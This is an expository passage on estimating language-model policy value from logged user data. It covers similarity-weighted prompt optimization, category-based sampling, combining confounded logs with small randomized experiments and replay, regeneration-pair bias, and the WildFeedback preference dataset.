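Newer methods give up on the exact text and compare groups of similar responses. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, consider a system that writes a personalised film description after choosing one of many short prompts. Their weight compares how likely the old and new policies are to produce *something like* the logged sentence $s$:

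$$w = \frac{\pi(\phi(s) \mid x)}{\pi_0(\phi(s) \mid x)},$$

where $\phi(s)$ stands for the neighbourhood of sentences similar to $s$. A click on "a tense heist film" then also counts as evidence about "a gripping heist film". Larger neighbourhoods make the weights less extreme, but they also lump together sentences that users would react to differently.

In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, the method did better with 500 records than the other methods did with 8,000. When a real language model wrote the descriptions, the method's average improvement was five times that of the others. A model trained on film ratings simulated the users, so nobody yet knows how much of this gain would hold for real users.

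Schweisthal and colleagues group responses more coarsely. Their method learns a small number of categories, which might resemble "terse" and "step-by-step", and estimates which category works best in each context. It considers only categories that the old system used often enough in similar contexts. It then samples from the old system until it gets a response in the chosen category. If the system gives terse answers 10% of the time, getting a terse one takes ten attempts on average.

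Instructing a model to be terse would take less computation than repeated sampling, but its terse answers might differ from the ones in the log. Repeated sampling avoids this difference. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that if unconfoundedness holds and the system can sample for as long as necessary, the value of the policy over categories equals the value of the resulting policy over the responses users see.

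On the film benchmark created by Kiyohara and colleagues, the method raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. On a second benchmark, with generated news headlines, it improved the reward by 0.048. Assigning the categories at random improved it by 0.040, and the gap between the two was within the margin of error, so the careful grouping evidently mattered little there. Both tests again measured success by simulated reward.

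### A large log, a small experiment and replayed outputs

None of these methods handles a log in which users chose the model for reasons nobody recorded. Jin and Syrgkanis address that case by adding data from a small experiment that assigns models at random and from a simulator that runs any model on a stored context to see what it would have written.

Their approach separates writing an output from scoring it. The simulator supplies the outputs, and the experiment supplies a scoring rule, $r^{*}(x,m)$, which is the average outcome when users in the experiment with context $x$ receive output $m$. The value of model $a$ in context $x$ is then

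$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^{*}(x,m)\big],$$

and averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value. The confounded log doesn't appear in the formula. A scoring rule learned from the log alone would be biased, because users there chose their own models.

The *identification theorem*, which proves that this formula gives the true value, needs five assumptions:

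- The experiment assigns models at random.
- The simulator reproduces what each model would write in the live product, and its outputs fall within the range that the experiment covered.
- The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a given user would react to a given output in the same way in both.
- Unrecorded user traits don't affect the output once the context and the model are fixed.
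- The contexts in the experiment come from the population the company cares about.

Another assumption of the underlying causal diagram is that a model affects the outcome only through its output. A visible model name or a difference in speed could violate this assumption, because either can change how users react to the same text.

For models in the experiment, random assignment alone would identify these values, because the company could compare average outcomes. Replay helps in practice when there are few records per model. With 20 models and 20 experimental records, each model has one record on average, but a scoring rule based on text lets the company use a reaction to one model's summary when scoring similar summaries from the other 19.

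The log can also make the scoring rule more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways to estimate the rule, and the table lists them with their results on a summarization benchmark. *Regret* is the reward lost by recommending a model other than the best one for each article. The last column shows how much higher each method's regret was, on average, than the best method's in the same setting.

| Estimator | How it learns to score outputs | Excess regret |
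|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools the log and the experiment, and chooses the log's weight by testing predictions on held-out experimental data | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only outcomes from the log | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Starts with scores from the log and uses the experiment to correct them | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Uses only outcomes from the experiment | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts with scores from the log and fits the remaining error to both sources | 24.0% |
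| Representation-EXP | Uses the log to summarize outputs in a few features, then fits scores to the experiment | 77.6% |

The benchmark consists of 48 difficult news articles and 20 stored summaries of each, one per system. A language model rated the summaries, and four simulated types of user gave different weights to qualities such as faithfulness and concision. Jin and Syrgkanis then drew artificial logs and experiments from this pool. OBS-Only ignores the experiment but still does surprisingly well, which suggests that the simulated confounding had a limited effect on its results.

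The differences among the top methods are also small compared with the noise. With 20 experimental records, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170 when the log contained 2,000 records and 0.0140 when it contained 20,000. EXP-Only doesn't use the log, so this difference of 0.0030 must come from sampling variation. CVCI's regret was lower than EXP-Only's by 0.0042 with the smaller log and 0.0020 with the larger one.

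The ranking changed with the definition of a good summary. When the reward rose steeply only for summaries close to excellent, EXP-Only had lower regret than CVCI (0.038 versus 0.042), and OBS-Only fell further behind, at 0.048.

A second benchmark used stored code changes from several coding agents. The reward depended on whether a change fixed the problem, how large the change was, and other measures of quality. Representation-EXP, which did worst on summaries, was among the best methods when the reward depended mostly on size and the other quality measures. Methods that used outcomes from the log overtook it once fixing the problem had a weight of more than about a quarter. The features Representation-EXP had learned from the log described what a change looked like, but predicted poorly whether the change worked.

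The researchers also ran a simulation in which they knew the true rewards. With 20 experimental records and a log of 20,000, CVCI performed best at all six levels of confounding. With 100 experimental records, using the experimental records alone was best at five of the six. The margins were small, but they suggest that a much larger confounded log can add little to even a modest experiment.

Doubly robust correction had mixed results. On the summaries, with 800 experimental records, it cut OBS-Only's error in estimating the models' overall values from 0.048 to 0.031. With 100 records, it raised EXP-Only's error from 0.109 to 0.250. Each of the 20 models had only about five records in that case, each with a weight of 20, so the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias.

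Neither benchmark used a real log of users choosing models, and Jin and Syrgkanis advise companies to confirm any decision with a live randomized test. Their theorem covers only single-round, stateless generation, in which a model gives one output and keeps no memory. The company can replay a model's first response, but not the message the user would have sent next. That message depends on the user's unrecorded skill and patience, and it becomes part of the model's next input. Replaying a whole conversation would require a simulated user who behaves like the real one.

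### Pairs built afterwards

A company can also try to use an ordinary log to compare responses to the same context. The simplest source is the regenerate button, but users often press it because they dislike the first response, which can heavily bias the comparison in favour of the second.

Suppose a model gives a good response 70% of the time, and users regenerate 50% of its bad responses and 5% of its good ones. Out of 2,000 responses, they regenerate 300 bad ones and 70 good ones. Each new response comes from the same model and also has a 70% chance of being good. In 210 of the 370 pairs the new response is better, in 21 it is worse, and in 139 both are equally good or bad. The new response is therefore better in 91% of the pairs that aren't ties, even though the model hasn't changed.

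If a new version always answered the regenerations, it would get this advantage without being any better than the old one. The company can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which version writes the second response and comparing the versions only on those second responses. The result would apply to requests where users wanted another try, which are probably harder than average.

To train a reward model, the company has to know which response the user preferred. If it labels every regenerated response as the winner, 160 of the 370 labels in the example (43%) are wrong or arbitrary. Continuing from the new response is some evidence that the user preferred it, but people also regenerate to collect ideas, such as company names, and may like the first suggestion best.

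Other pairs contain a response that the user never saw. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with about 149,000 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 searched these for messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for revision, and found them in about 13% of the conversations. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarized what that person seemed to want and wrote a new response with the summary as an instruction. This produced 20,281 pairs, each with the new response marked as preferred over the original.

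The user's complaint is evidence against the original response, although GPT-4 sometimes misclassifies it. GPT-4's agreement with human labellers on dissatisfaction was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The user never judged the rewrite, so there is no comparable evidence for it. Shi and colleagues also made versions of the dataset in which smaller models wrote both responses, one with the summarized preference and one without, so the user had seen neither.

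The labels were checked by having GPT-4 compare the two responses in 500 sampled pairs. With a checklist of the user's preferences, GPT-4 chose its own rewrites more than 70% of the time. Without the checklist, it often preferred the response written without the user's preferences. The check therefore shows mainly that the rewrites followed the summary. GPT-4 had also detected the complaint, summarized the preference and written the new response, so an early misunderstanding could go unnoticed at every later step.

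GPT-4 also sees the user's complaint before it writes the new answer, which the original model could not. If a user asks how to structure a literature review and then complains that the answer is too elementary, GPT-4 can write a more advanced one. A reward model that sees only the original request may learn to favor advanced answers for everyone who asks this question. This repeats the problem of experts and novices, because the users who complain set the standard for everyone else.

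In the main dataset, GPT-4 wrote every preferred response, while the rejected ones came from whichever ChatGPT model the user had been talking to. A reward model could also learn to recognise GPT-4's style instead of what the users had asked for.

Models trained on the pairs did better on automatic benchmarks and in GPT-4's checklist comparisons, so the data contain useful information. These results don't show whether the original users would have preferred the rewrites. When a user complains, a live product could easily check this by showing the rewrite next to the original response while the conversation is still open and asking which one the user prefers.
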